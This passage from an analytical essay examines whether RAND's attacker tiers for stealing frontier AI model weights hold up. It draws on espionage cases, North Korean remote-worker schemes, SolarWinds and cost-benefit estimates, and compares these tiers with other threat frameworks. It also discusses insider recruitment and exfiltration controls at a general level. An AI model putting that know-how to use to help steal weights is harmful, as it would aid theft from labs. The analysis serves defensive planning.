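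Xu passed two of the three tests. He could start the process, and in about two months he was meeting the right specialist in person. But he failed to finish, because after thirteen months he still had no access to GE's design files, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. His budget had little to do with the failure. The $3,500 and the $7,000 together come to about a tenth of one percent of an OC4 operation's $10 million, and nothing suggests that a bigger offer would have kept the FBI away. A researcher who only copied a file would have had no foreign trip to explain and no handler to meet.

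An investigation like this can also endanger other recruitments. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, heard the case of a different engineer named Zheng, who worked on turbine seals at GE Power and spoke at the same Nanjing university in the summer of 2017. The FBI's Cincinnati office learned of his talk that November during what the court calls an unrelated investigation. A state that approaches many people through the same institution can't treat those approaches as independent attempts.

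Xu had more success elsewhere. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, he recruited insiders at a French engine maker's facility in China, and one of them put malware on a visiting French employee's computer. His colleagues also copied guests' computers in their hotel rooms while the guests were at dinner. Both methods required the target to come to China, where Xu's ministry had far more freedom to act. A state that can get an employee to travel may not need that employee's consent.

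He also handled a planted agent. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, formally became an agent of the ministry in January 2014. Ji joined the US Army in May 2016, through a program for foreigners with valuable skills, and an OC4 operation would have run out of time before then. He planned to get citizenship quickly and then a top secret clearance. More than two years after signing up, he had a military ID but not the access he wanted, and he ended up describing his plans to an undercover FBI agent.

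### North Korean IT workers

North Korea is far poorer than China, but as far as anyone knows, it has put far more of its people on the payrolls of Western companies. Its IT workers use stolen or purchased identities to get remote jobs. Accomplices in the United States keep the company laptops in "laptop farms," and the workers operate them from abroad so that the workers appear to be in the country. Fortune (2025) reported that hundreds of Fortune 500 companies had hired thousands of these workers, and cited UN estimates that the scheme earns the government $250 million to $600 million a year.

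It has continued on a similar scale in 2026. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a single operation that used at least 80 stolen identities, placed workers at more than 100 American companies and earned over $5 million. In a separate case, the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* says that North Koreans used identities bought from one man to get jobs at 40 companies. The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reported in October that a new set of cases affected more than 70 companies. Reddy's *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (2026) reported that the authorities charged 14 people and seized 187 devices, but made only two arrests. Some companies may appear in several of these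 counts, so adding them up could overstate the total, which CyberScoop describes as undetermined.

Money doesn't limit this kind of placement, because the workers pay for themselves. SC Media's *North Korea's IT worker scheme funds Russia's war effort, report finds* (2026) summarizes research by the security firm DTEX, which found that the workers earn salaries and pass part of them up to the state. The scheme also draws on an older practice of sending labor abroad. Greig (2026), in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*, places the IT teams in China and about 40 other countries. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), produced by a group of 11 governments, covers North Korean laborers more generally, and the group notified 35 countries before publishing it. A comparison of budgets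 would not show that North Korea has thousands of people it can send, that its government takes much of their pay, or that it has little reason to care about being caught.

The scheme meets the first of the three tests very well, since the state decides when to apply, but it is less clear that it reaches the right people. The workers are mostly after wages, so any well-paid remote job will do, whereas someone who wants a model's weights needs a particular kind of job at a particular company. In an invented example where each application has a 1 percent chance of success, a thousand applications across the economy would produce about ten jobs. If one lab advertised 20 suitable positions in a year, applying for all of them would give an 18 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). Anyone hired would still need permission to read the weights, which a careful lab would not give to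 a remote worker in their first month.

RAND's scores for placing a candidate apply to a trained agent in a sensitive job, so North Korea's success with ordinary jobs does not prove the scores wrong. But it suggests that most of the difficulty is in moving from an ordinary job to a sensitive one, rather than in getting hired. A worker already on the company network might also help a hacking team without getting permission to read the weights.

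North Korea is one of the world's poorest states, yet it places many insiders, so critics of the ranking can fairly say that placement does not track budget. They can't conclude that richer states are worse at placing insiders, because a rich state doesn't need the salaries and may prefer a few careful placements that never come to light. No criminal gang is known to have done anything comparable to North Korea's placements. The case is therefore good evidence against measuring attackers by money, but rather weak evidence against ranking states above gangs.

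### One success among many attempts

Defenders of a single scale have a strong reply to all these cases. A state needs only one insider, and the public mostly hears about the ones who got caught. Even in Herbig's data, 155 of the 209 passed on information before the authorities stopped them, and 56 of them spied for at least five years. Those who haven't been caught presumably did better. If each approach has a 5 percent chance of success, 20 independent approaches would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one insider (1 − 0.95²⁰).

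That calculation leaves out the people who report the approach. Suppose that each person approached accepts with probability p, reports the approach with probability r, and otherwise does nothing, and that one report ends the campaign. Even with an unlimited number of people to approach, the chance of an acceptance before the first report would be p / (p + r). If p is 5 percent and r is 20 percent, approaching more people cannot raise that chance above 20 percent.

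A skilled recruiter can make reports much less likely. The invitation to Zheng was only for a university lecture, and he kept quiet about it. If r falls to 2 percent, the chance of success rises to 71 percent. This is a professional service's clearest advantage over a gang, because its officers know how to ask for very little at first and it has institutions that make the request look normal. But the state also needs enough people to ask. If only ten people at a lab have the right access, the chance falls to 37 percent, because the recruiter may run out of candidates before anyone says yes. A lab can therefore reduce its risk by limiting the number of people with access and by making it easy for them to report odd invitations without embarrassment.

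One report may not end a state's efforts. After Xu's arrest, other officers in his ministry could still try again the next year under another cover. More time helps a state because it can make new attempts and because new employees join the lab. An OC5 operation can wait for a promising person to get promoted, as Kuo's contact in effect did with Fondren, or for a volunteer to appear. The defenders' case is therefore much stronger for OC5 than for OC4. An OC4 operation gets one year and must reach one of a few people at a single lab. The evidence that it could do so is Bergersen, some unknown part of the Soviet third, and little else.

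The critics' evidence is also incomplete. Most known spies volunteered, but this does not show that states can't recruit insiders. An intelligence service with plenty of volunteers has less need to approach anyone, so a low number of recruits could mean either that recruiting is difficult or that it was unnecessary. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how often services tried to recruit someone.

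A useful record would list every attempt by a state to get an insider at a named organization, including failed attempts. For each one, it would give the route, the access the state needed, the budget, the deadline, and whether the person accepted, refused, ignored or reported the approach. It would need to separate insiders the state found from those who volunteered. The same information about gangs, together with the rate at which employees steal files on their own, would allow a direct comparison between tiers.

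Intelligence services have such records but won't publish them for decades, if ever. The VPK's list of requests comes closest, and historians could learn more from it if they could match each request to the agent who met it and the date. Labs could collect some of the data now. They could share counts of suspicious approaches and fake job applicants, although these would miss the ones that succeeded undetected. With their staff's general consent, they could also send invitations like the one Zheng received and see how many people report them, or hire testers to apply for sensitive jobs under false names. Such tests would measure how easily an outsider can make contact with staff or get hired, but not whether a real employee would betray the company.

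A dozen cases would be enough to tell whether states can usually get a suitable insider within a year or can do so only rarely, provided that somebody chose the cases before knowing how they ended. If states succeeded 80 percent of the time, the chance of six or fewer successes in 12 independent attempts would be about 2 percent. If they succeeded only 20 percent of the time, the chance of seven or more would be about 0.4 percent. Herbig's database of 209 Americans can't be used for this test, because it includes only people who had agreed to spy.

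## Whether states will wait, take risks and put one target first

A state can have the people, money and access needed for an OC5 operation but never use them against an AI lab. Its government must first decide that the lab justifies a large team for several years, that the weights are worth the risk of the theft being discovered, and that the lab should come before other targets. Critics of the single ranking think governments will often decide against such an operation.

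The feasibility scores take willingness into account, but they don't show whether a state would put stealing model weights ahead of its other goals. RAND asked its experts whether an attacker would go ahead with each attack "when necessary to steal model weights," so they were judging how far an attacker would go after deciding to steal the weights. A state might be willing to bribe an engineer for a model it wanted but still give another target priority.

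### Patience

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells network management software. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid a backdoor in one of the company's updates, and about 18,000 customers downloaded the update. The company's investigation produced an unusually complete timeline of the attack.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 4, 2019 | The attackers' first confirmed access to SolarWinds (the company later said they may have arrived that January) |
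| September 12, 2019 | They begin inserting test code into the product |
| November 4, 2019 | They end the test |
| February 20, 2020 | They compile the backdoor |
| March 26, 2020 | The first infected update becomes available to customers |
| June 4, 2020 | They remove their malware from the machines that build the software |
| December 12, 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the backdoor from FireEye, a security firm that found it while investigating its own breach |

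The attackers were inside SolarWinds for 204 days before any customer could download the backdoor. They spent nearly eight weeks of that time checking that they could alter the product without anyone noticing. Once installed, the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting them. The whole effort lasted at least 15 months, longer than RAND's definition of an OC4 operation allows.

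SolarWinds is good evidence that a state can be patient, but not that it will be patient with one target. The US government counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers went on to exploit, or roughly 0.6 percent of those that downloaded the update. The long preparation gave the SVR thousands of networks to choose from, so the operation could succeed even if many of them proved useless, whereas an operation against one lab has no other targets to fall back on.

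Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, estimated that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. An OC5 operation has a headcount of 1,000. Microsoft was one of the victims, so it had some reason to make the attackers sound formidable. Even if Smith was right, 1,000 engineers for 109 exploited organizations is about nine per organization, close to the size of an OC3 gang.

Some states have waited even longer. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. But a few people can maintain access while the rest of the organization works on something else. Keeping 1,000 specialists on one unfinished theft for that long would take far more commitment.

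A change of leadership could end that commitment. China's military created its Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015 to bring together space, cyber and electronic warfare. In April 2024 it dissolved the force and divided the work among aerospace, cyberspace and information support forces. A team can lose its commander or its budget in a reorganization like this, but no public evidence links this one to an abandoned operation. Almost two years later, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) still called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks in its annual threat assessment. The reorganization also did not affect the Ministry of State Security, the civilian ministry that employed Xu Yanjun and is at least as likely as the military to go after a company's secrets.

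Even a modest annual risk of cancellation adds up over a long operation. Suppose an operation has a 20 percent chance each year of losing its backing. It would have an 80 percent chance of running to the end if it took one year, but only a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) if it took four. With an annual risk of 5 percent, the four-year figure would be 81 percent. A top-priority operation is presumably less likely to lose its backing in any given year than a routine one, but it also needs that backing for longer.

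Demands for quick results also shorten operations. A contractor that sells stolen inboxes one at a time, as i-Soon allegedly did, can't spend two years targeting a lab that may yield nothing. A salaried intelligence officer can, unless superiors judge the year's work by the number of reports produced.

AI models also go out of date. A state that took four years to reach a particular set of weights would probably find that the lab had replaced the model several times. Waiting still makes sense if the state wants lasting access to the lab, because it can then take whichever model is newest when it gets in. But the lab will also have changed its systems and staff, so access gained in the first year may not last until the fourth.

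### How the United States approved Glowing Symphony

Few records show how a government weighs the risks of a cyber operation. Declassified papers on Operation Glowing Symphony are the main exception. Cyber Command set up a task force against the Islamic State in May 2016. According to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force ARES Operation Glowing Symphony* (2018), the operation was authorized late that year, and the task force began it in November.

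According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation Glowing Symphony*, planners had to produce a concept of operations, a legal review, a political-military assessment, and an estimate of what intelligence the government would gain or lose for every offensive mission. They also had to check that their targets did not conflict with other agencies' work.

Cyber Command sent its plan to the other agencies, briefed Pentagon and State Department officials, and held a conference to address their concerns. A targeting board then confirmed that the Islamic State was a valid military target. But according to The Wall Street Journal, at least one agency formally objected to the scope or necessity of the attack. The command's leaders could not resolve every objection, so they took the dispute to the secretary of defense through an almost unprecedented procedure. The Deputies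 Committee and the Cabinet-level Principals Committee then held a series of meetings.

The delay kept the operation from going ahead as designed, but U.S. Cyber Command judged that the timing achieved the desired effect and that the operation succeeded. CyberScoop quotes one briefing that called the vetting of targets too "lengthy and difficult," and another that called the process for avoiding conflicts between agencies "too immature to execute." The initial approval covered only 30 days, after which the command had to coordinate with the other agencies again.

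The United States was at war with the Islamic State, which had no support in Washington, yet one agency could still delay the attack. This supports the critics' view that a state doesn't act as a single attacker with a single tolerance for risk. But the objections changed the operation without stopping it, and the work before the attack took about six months. A year-long OC4 operation could absorb a similar delay, though it would have less time for everything else.

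American caution also depended on the policy at the time. A Cyber Command presentation posted by the National Security Archive (2019) implies that an Obama-era directive on cyber operations affected how the military chose targets. One slide mentions the directive in the context of "What we can't change." President Trump changed it in 2018, and C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020) reports that the government had since streamlined its approvals. A lab that counted on a hostile state's caution would be relying on a policy that the next leader could quickly reverse.

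The case is a limited guide to the theft of weights. Glowing Symphony was a military attack meant to disrupt, while spy agencies usually steal secrets under separate legal authorities. Smeets notes that the type of operation also affects the review, and that self-spreading malware such as Stuxnet is harder for lawyers to vet because it is difficult to call back. There are no comparable records from China or Russia, where fewer agencies may be able to object.

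Any competent service probably does some version of one part of the American review, the estimate of intelligence gained and lost. Suppose a service can already read a lab's internal messages. Copying several terabytes of weights might trigger an alarm and end that access, so the officers who rely on the messages would have good reason to oppose the theft. U.S. Cyber Command raised a similar concern about its tools when it advised against unnecessarily risking sophisticated capabilities in follow-on operations. An employee who plans to copy one file and leave has no other operation to protect.

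### The 2015 agreement

The best-known attempt to measure state restraint concerns China. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage against governments.

FireEye, in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), examined 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China. Of the intrusions, 182 were on American networks and the rest were in 25 other countries. The number of intrusions fell by some 90 percent over about two years.

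The agreement can't be the whole explanation, because FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Several other causes fit the timing better:

- **Exposure and punishment.** In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant publicly traced years of theft to a Chinese military unit, and in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of its officers. The United States was also preparing sanctions in the weeks before the agreement.
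- **Reform at home.** Xi was reorganizing the military and prosecuting corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private clients.
- **Better concealment.** Chinese groups may have carried out fewer but more careful intrusions, with more of the work going to the Ministry of State Security. FireEye would then have missed a larger share of them.

Later evidence suggests that concealment was at least part of the answer. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two members of a Chinese group, APT10, with a hacking campaign that began around 2014 and reached many companies through the firms that managed their computers. Much of it took place while the counts were falling. Xu pursued aviation secrets from 2013 to 2018, and he approached the engineer at GE Aviation 18 months after the agreement.

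Concealment could explain a good part of the measured decline without explaining all of it. In a hypothetical example, Chinese groups carry out 100 intrusions a year and FireEye detects 60 percent of them. If the groups then cut back to 30 intrusions and hide them well enough that FireEye detects only 20 percent, the count falls from 60 to 6. The measured decline is 90 percent, but the real decline is 70 percent.

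The restraint didn't last, whatever its cause. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, then a senior adviser at the NSA, was saying China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. Critics can cite the years in between as some evidence that a powerful state will hold back once exposure starts to harm its interests. That is much less reassuring for a lab, because a government that wants to avoid trouble will presumably first give up the thefts that are easiest to detect and least valuable, and frontier model weights would be among the last things it stopped trying to steal.

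### What one large operation displaces

A government's patience and willingness to take risks don't help it attack a lab if it has assigned the team elsewhere. RAND's ceilings for OC4 and OC5 roughly indicate what a government gives up by concentrating on one target. RAND says only that an OC5 operation takes "years," so the table assumes four years.

| | One OC4 operation | One OC5 operation | Ratio |
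|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million | $1 billion | 100 |
| Staff at any one time | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total labor | 100 person-years | 4,000 person-years | 40 |

One OC5 operation uses as much money as 100 OC4 operations, and as many staff as ten at any one time, or 40 over the four years. If staff were interchangeable, the choice would be much harder for a state short of money than for one short of people. But OC5 also requires expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and the few people who have it are likely to be in demand for every other operation.

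Spread over four years, the OC5 operation costs $250 million a year. The budgets RAND cites show that this would be a heavier burden for a poor state than for a rich one.

| Program | Annual budget | Number of OC4 budgets | Share taken by one OC5 operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military cyber operations, 2020 | $3.7 billion | 370 | 7% |
| North Korea, higher estimate | $800 million | 80 | 31% |
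| North Korea, lower estimate | $400 million | 40 | 63% |

The operation would be a large but ordinary commitment for the United States, while North Korea would have to commit between a third and two-thirds of its program. This is one reason to reserve OC5 for the most capable states rather than assume that every hostile government can reach it.

The American budget excludes a further $2.6 billion for training and most of what the intelligence agencies spend. The Washington Post put the whole secret intelligence budget for 2013 at $52.6 billion, and $250 million would be about half a percent of that. The North Korean estimate comes from a 2015 BBC interview with a defector, so comparing it with an American budget from 2020 can show little more than a difference in scale.

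North Korea also makes money from hacking, with the U.S. Intelligence Community putting its income from cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes at $1 billion a year or more. If the program costs $400 million to $800 million a year, each dollar spent brings in at least $1.25 to $2.50. At those average rates, moving $250 million a year to stealing weights would also lose the regime $310 million to $625 million in income. The loss would probably be smaller, because the government would take people off its least profitable work first. Even so, the weights would have to be very valuable to justify the switch, since North Korea needs cash for its weapons programs and has few chips to run a large model.

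War can also take resources away. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, Iran struggled during its 12-day war with Israel in 2025 to defend itself against Israeli cyberattacks and to respond with its own. A government in that position is unlikely to keep its best people on a slow operation against a foreign company.

The American total of 231 operations in 2011 is harder to interpret. If all of them had reached the OC4 ceiling, they would have cost $2.31 billion and required 23,100 people for a year, but many were probably much smaller. The total is for offensive operations, and ordinary electronic spying was far more common. RAND notes that the agencies planned to place millions of implants, which are hidden devices or programs that give an attacker continuing access.

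The Washington Post story behind the number gives a more useful measure of limited attention. It described GENIE, an NSA program that had active implants on 68,975 machines in 2011. With a staff of 1,870, the program made full use of only 8,448 of them, about 12 percent, because it lacked the people to exploit the rest. An OC5 team of 1,000 would have taken more than half of that staff. AI agents could now do much of this work, so a shortage of labor probably protects neglected targets less than it did in 2011.

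The same story reported that nearly three-quarters of the 231 operations, about 170 in one year, were against top-priority targets. That is far too many for all of them to have been OC5. A lab could therefore be one of a hostile government's top priorities and still face only OC4 operations.

### Why priority is already part of OC5

Defenders of the ranking can answer the argument from opportunity cost by pointing to the definition of OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reuse the 2024 definitions, reserve OC5 for "the handful of operations most prioritized" by the most capable states. An operation in that group already has priority for money and staff. If a government assigns its best people to another target, the lab it neglected never faced an OC5 operation. Under this definition, the fact that states have other priorities does not count against the order of the tiers.

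The reply succeeds because the tiers rank operations, not governments. It also answers part of the argument about patience, since the definition gives the operation years to work, but it doesn't answer the argument about risk. A government can put a target first and still refuse to send armed men into a data center in California, perhaps because the owner's government would retaliate over a target that important. RAND's experts seem to have partly agreed, since they scored the armed break-in only 4 at OC5, where more than half of the attacks score 5.

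Priority can also change during an operation. If a government approves $1 billion and four years, then cancels the work after 18 months and $200 million, the operation falls somewhere between OC4 and OC5. To assign a tier, a defender has to guess how long the government's interest will last.

"Top priority" could mean first among the year's cyber operations or first among everything the state does. RAND's definition, with its ceiling of $1 billion, fits the narrower meaning. If a government came to regard an American model as it once regarded the atomic bomb, it could exceed the top of RAND's scale by spending many times that amount and involving its whole diplomatic and military apparatus. Opportunity cost therefore limits how often states mount their largest operations, but it sets no firm limit on their size.

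Defining OC5 to include the priority a state gives its target moves the uncertainty from the ranking to the choice of tier. This is a problem for a lab that uses the tiers to plan, because it can be confident that OC5 is worse than OC4 and still have no idea which of them it will face.

### Whether model weights would come first

Official assessments show growing foreign interest in American AI, but they do not say that any state has made stealing model weights a top priority. The 2025 American threat assessment said that China had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and that it had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies on three continents to get past technological hurdles. A single frontier model can take up terabytes, so stealing one could require moving more data than China reportedly took from those companies.

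In a March 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community repeated the 2030 goal and attributed China's progress to its talent, datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. The published assessment's sections on AI and cyber threats do not mention the theft of model weights. This omission is weak evidence that the threat is small, because the published version leaves out classified findings and covers threats as varied as fentanyl and missiles. But it suggests that weight theft was not among the dangers the agencies most wanted to publicize.

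The warnings had become more direct by December, when the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). This is the clearest official confirmation that spies, and not just commercial rivals, are interested in the labs. It doesn't reveal what they want, which might be a company's weights, custom
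 data, research plans or government contracts. The scale is also unclear, since "actively" could describe a few phishing emails or a program of many years.

A more expensive operation needs a more valuable target or a better chance of success. An operation that costs C and has a chance p of success is worth mounting only if p × V is greater than C, where V is the value of the weights to the thief. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that theft saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars and probably a lot more. If V is $200 million, a $10 million OC4 operation is worthwhile with any chance of success above 5 percent, but a $1 billion OC5 operation would lose money even if it were certain to succeed. If the OC5 operation had a 50 percent chance of success, the weights would have to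 be worth more than $2 billion to justify it.

A government might well value the weights that highly. Training costs have risen since Nevo's estimate, and a state that can't buy enough advanced chips may be unable to train an equal model at any price. It may also care about military uses that never appear in a company's accounts. But by this calculation, an OC5 operation makes sense only if the state values the weights for much more than the savings on training.

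Theft is worth even less to a state that has cheaper ways of catching up. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, "not merely a supplement." They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens with millions of requests, often sent through resellers that hid their origin, and had significantly shortened their development times. Suppose a stolen model would be worth $2 billion to China and distillation already supplies three-quarters of that value. Theft would then add only $500 million, which is too little to justify an OC5 operation but more than enough to justify an OC4 one.

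Better defenses against distillation could therefore make stealing the weights more attractive. The advisory shows strong demand for model capabilities, and companies that lost their cheap source of them might ask their government for help. The Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but that does not mean it ordered them, and nothing in the advisory indicates that a Chinese intelligence service tried to steal the weights.

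A state might also prefer a lab's research ideas to its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state that learned two years' worth of a competitor's methods would need only about an eighth (0.5³) of the computing power for the same performance. For a country with its own chips and engineers, those methods could be worth more than one finished model, and a researcher could reveal the most important parts in conversation. The study suggests that a lab might protect its weights at a higher level than its ideas if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights, but leaves that judgment to the lab.

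None of this gives a lab much protection from OC4 operations, which the leading states can run more than 100 times a year. A state that ran one against each of five leading labs every year would spend up to $50 million and use 500 people, and it could still run at least 95 other operations a year.

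## Whether tiers are useful if states do not dominate

A security team could accept most of the critics' evidence about states and still plan by RAND's tiers. The team has to decide how well to protect a model before anyone tries to steal it, and what states can do will still be unsettled then. On this third view, a tier is a planning assumption, like the flood height an engineer uses to design a bridge even though floods also differ in speed and debris.

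### Why companies want levels in order

Many AI companies have promised in writing to give their more dangerous models better protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes these frontier AI frameworks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) as plans for managing severe risks from highly capable models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares 12 of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the common elements include thresholds for dangerous capabilities and security for model weights. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it built its original 2023 policy on if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic should add stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the weights.

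RAND uses tiers because companies and policymakers want to match rising model capabilities to rising security requirements. This requires safeguards ordered from weaker to stronger. Suppose a company promised to strengthen security as its models became more capable, but described its protection with separate scores for software, staff, buildings and suppliers. If its next model came with a higher score for software and a lower one for staff, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the company had kept its promise.

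RAND also wanted a shared vocabulary. General security frameworks increasingly let each organization define its own requirements, and RAND warns that organizations can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker. That is more tolerable when a company risks only its own money than when a stolen model could harm other people. But RAND also warns that a fixed list can distract a company from the threats it actually faces, so it offers the levels as a starting point to adapt, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls them "security thresholds."

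The vocabulary of tiers has caught on. In December 2026, Faisal quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official, as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not even fully at Rand SL-3." Anthropic disputed the assessments, but both sides were referring to the same scale.

The best argument for the planning view is that it only requires defenses to be nested, not attackers. A lab at SL4 has every control from SL3, including the ones for insiders. If it turns out that a disgruntled researcher can do something a state can't, the lab still has controls against both. RAND can define each level to include the controls below it because labs choose what to build, but it can't decide what attackers are able to do.

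Some other fields have ordered levels of protection without ranking attackers. A biosafety level, for example, depends largely on how dangerous a germ is and how it spreads. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires, modeled on the CDC's biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards. AI companies could copy the form of these scales, but knowing whether a set of safeguards would stop a thief still requires deciding what the thief can do.

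### What the union of measures costs

SL3 combines the measures against gangs with those against insiders, so a lab that reaches it is protected against everyone in OC3. The cost of SL3 depends on how much the two sets of measures overlap. Suppose stopping gangs and stopping insiders would each cost a lab $6 million. If $2 million of each sum pays for the same measures, SL3 costs $10 million, and a lab with no reason to fear insiders wastes $4 million. If the shared part is $5 million, SL3 costs $7 million and that lab wastes only $1 million.

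The overlap is probably large. RAND points out that measures against insiders also work against outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. A hacker who steals a researcher's login faces the same obstacles as the researcher would. If fewer people can reach the weights, there are fewer logins worth stealing, and if the lab's software doesn't let users copy the weights, a stolen login is less useful. Other SL3 measures, such as sweeping the premises for intruders, protect much less against a researcher who is allowed to be there.

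The order in which a lab adds controls is a more serious problem than the waste. RAND generally recommends that a lab's controls at one level be mature before it spends much on the next, because costs rise steeply. The main exception is for measures that take a long time to build, which a lab in a hurry may need to start early. RAND makes no specific exception based on the attackers a particular lab faces, although its general advice to adapt the levels would cover this.

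If hardware limited the data leaving the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, copying a four-terabyte model would take about 46 days. That delay would hinder a researcher trying to steal the weights quickly at least as much as a foreign intelligence service. RAND first lists such limits at SL4, one level above the one meant to stop such insiders. SL3 has other controls on copying, including restricted software interfaces and approval by more than one person. RAND's experts also argued heatedly about rate limits, which some considered incredibly useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. But a lab that worried mainly about its own staff might reasonably want a rate limit before it had finished the rest of SL3.

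The levels give even less guidance about which of a level's measures to implement first. RAND found that experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each level than about which ones improved security most. A lab that can afford only half of the SL3 measures therefore has no agreed way to choose among them.

A single level also hides where a lab is weak. Because a lab must have all the controls in a level to qualify for it, its overall level is in effect the lowest that it reaches in any category:

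L = min(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ)

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the lab's levels for software, staff, buildings and so on. A lab at level 4 for software and buildings but level 2 for staff is at level 2 overall, and so is a lab at level 2 in everything. The first lab mostly needs an insider program, while the second needs improvements everywhere. When Rosen put two companies just below SL3, readers couldn't tell which kind of lab either was. Anyone with the full list of levels can work out the overall level, but not the reverse. A lab could therefore keep the list for its own planning and publish the minimum.

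### Schemes that keep the dimensions apart

Engineers who protect factories and power plants have used such lists for years. In *Security Assurance Levels*, Gilsinn and Schierholz (2010) proposed describing the security of an industrial system with a vector, or list, of separate levels. Safety engineers had long used one number, based on the probability that a component would fail. Gilsinn and Schierholz thought security was much harder to reduce to one number because the systems, the consequences and the circumstances of an attack vary so widely. The ISA/IEC 62443 standards for industrial systems now use the idea, dividing protection into seven areas, including authentication, confidentiality and restrictions on data flow, and allowing a separate level from 0 to 4 in each. A plant with few secrets could aim for level 1 in confidentiality and level 3 in restricting data flow.

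Those standards still rank attackers on one scale, however. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and the attacker's resources and motivation rise together from level 2 to level 4. The standards split up only the defenses, so an organization can plan with a vector of defenses without deciding whether the strongest attackers are strongest at everything.

The Generic Threat Matrix, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, instead scores attackers on two families of attributes. In *Cyber Threat Metrics*, Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012) complain that many threat models are little more than a series of labels, such as hackers, organized crime and nation states, which reinforce what people already believe about each group.

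| Family | Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Intensity | How far the attacker will go and what it will risk |
| Commitment | Stealth | How well it keeps its plans and organization secret |
| Commitment | Time | How long it can spend preparing |
| Resources | Technical personnel | How many people can build and carry out the attack |
| Resources | Knowledge | Skill with computers and, separately, with physical systems |
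| Resources | Access | Ability to get someone inside a restricted system |

This list includes nearly every factor in the dispute about states. Intensity covers willingness to take risks, time covers patience, and access covers insiders. The list leaves out money, which Mateski and colleagues treat as a multiplier. Funding can raise an attacker's knowledge or access, but it can also reduce stealth, because an attacker who buys outside help is easier to detect. A larger budget can therefore raise some of an attacker's scores while lowering another, which RAND's scale cannot record.

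The matrix by Mateski and colleagues collapses an attacker's attributes into eight levels. A Level 1 attacker has the highest capability on every attribute and a Level 8 attacker has the lowest. Analysts put anyone who doesn't fit into the level with the most similar profile. Mateski and colleagues say that no attribute inherently depends on another, but they also assume that attackers with more technical staff "will necessarily have" greater intensity, knowledge and access, because more people create more opportunities. They therefore assume that these attributes rise together, which separate scores could have tested. For example, a researcher who can already copy a model's weights has better access than most intelligence services, even when working alone.

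MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, has a similar method called Cyber Prep. It rates attackers on capability, intent and targeting (how narrowly and persistently an attacker pursues one organization). According to Mateski and colleagues, MITRE's examples include an attacker with high capability but low intent and targeting, a combination that fits none of Sandia's eight levels. This profile fits reasonably well a state that could steal from a lab but has put other targets first.

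NIST, the US standards agency, also separates those three qualities in its 2012 guide to risk assessment, Special Publication 800-30, and rates each from very low to very high. But its capability scale combines expertise, resources and opportunities. An insider with excellent access and little skill might get the same middling rating as a fairly skilled outsider with no access, although the two call for different defenses.

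Mateski and colleagues see merit in both approaches. Three qualities with five ratings each can form 125 combinations (5³), while an analyst with eight levels only has to find the closest match, which will be good enough in most cases. They add that a defender of the eight-level matrix could argue that capability and intent are correlated. If capable attackers are nearly always determined too, most of the 125 combinations never occur and the eight levels leave out little information. The correlation is probably strong among outside attackers, but a lab can infer very little from it about its own employees.

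Even when attackers can be ranked on a single scale, ordinal ratings don't show how far apart they are. Mateski and colleagues quote the security specialist Andrew Jaquith, who argues that turning subjective ratings into numbers doesn't make them measurements. On RAND's five-point scale, a control that lowered an attack's chance of success from 58 percent to 42 percent would leave the attack's score at 3, while one that lowered the chance from 42 percent to 38 percent would reduce the score from 3 to 2. A lab that chose controls by their effect on the scores would pick the second, even though it lowers the chance of success by only a quarter as much.

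### Spending $10 million by tier and by profile

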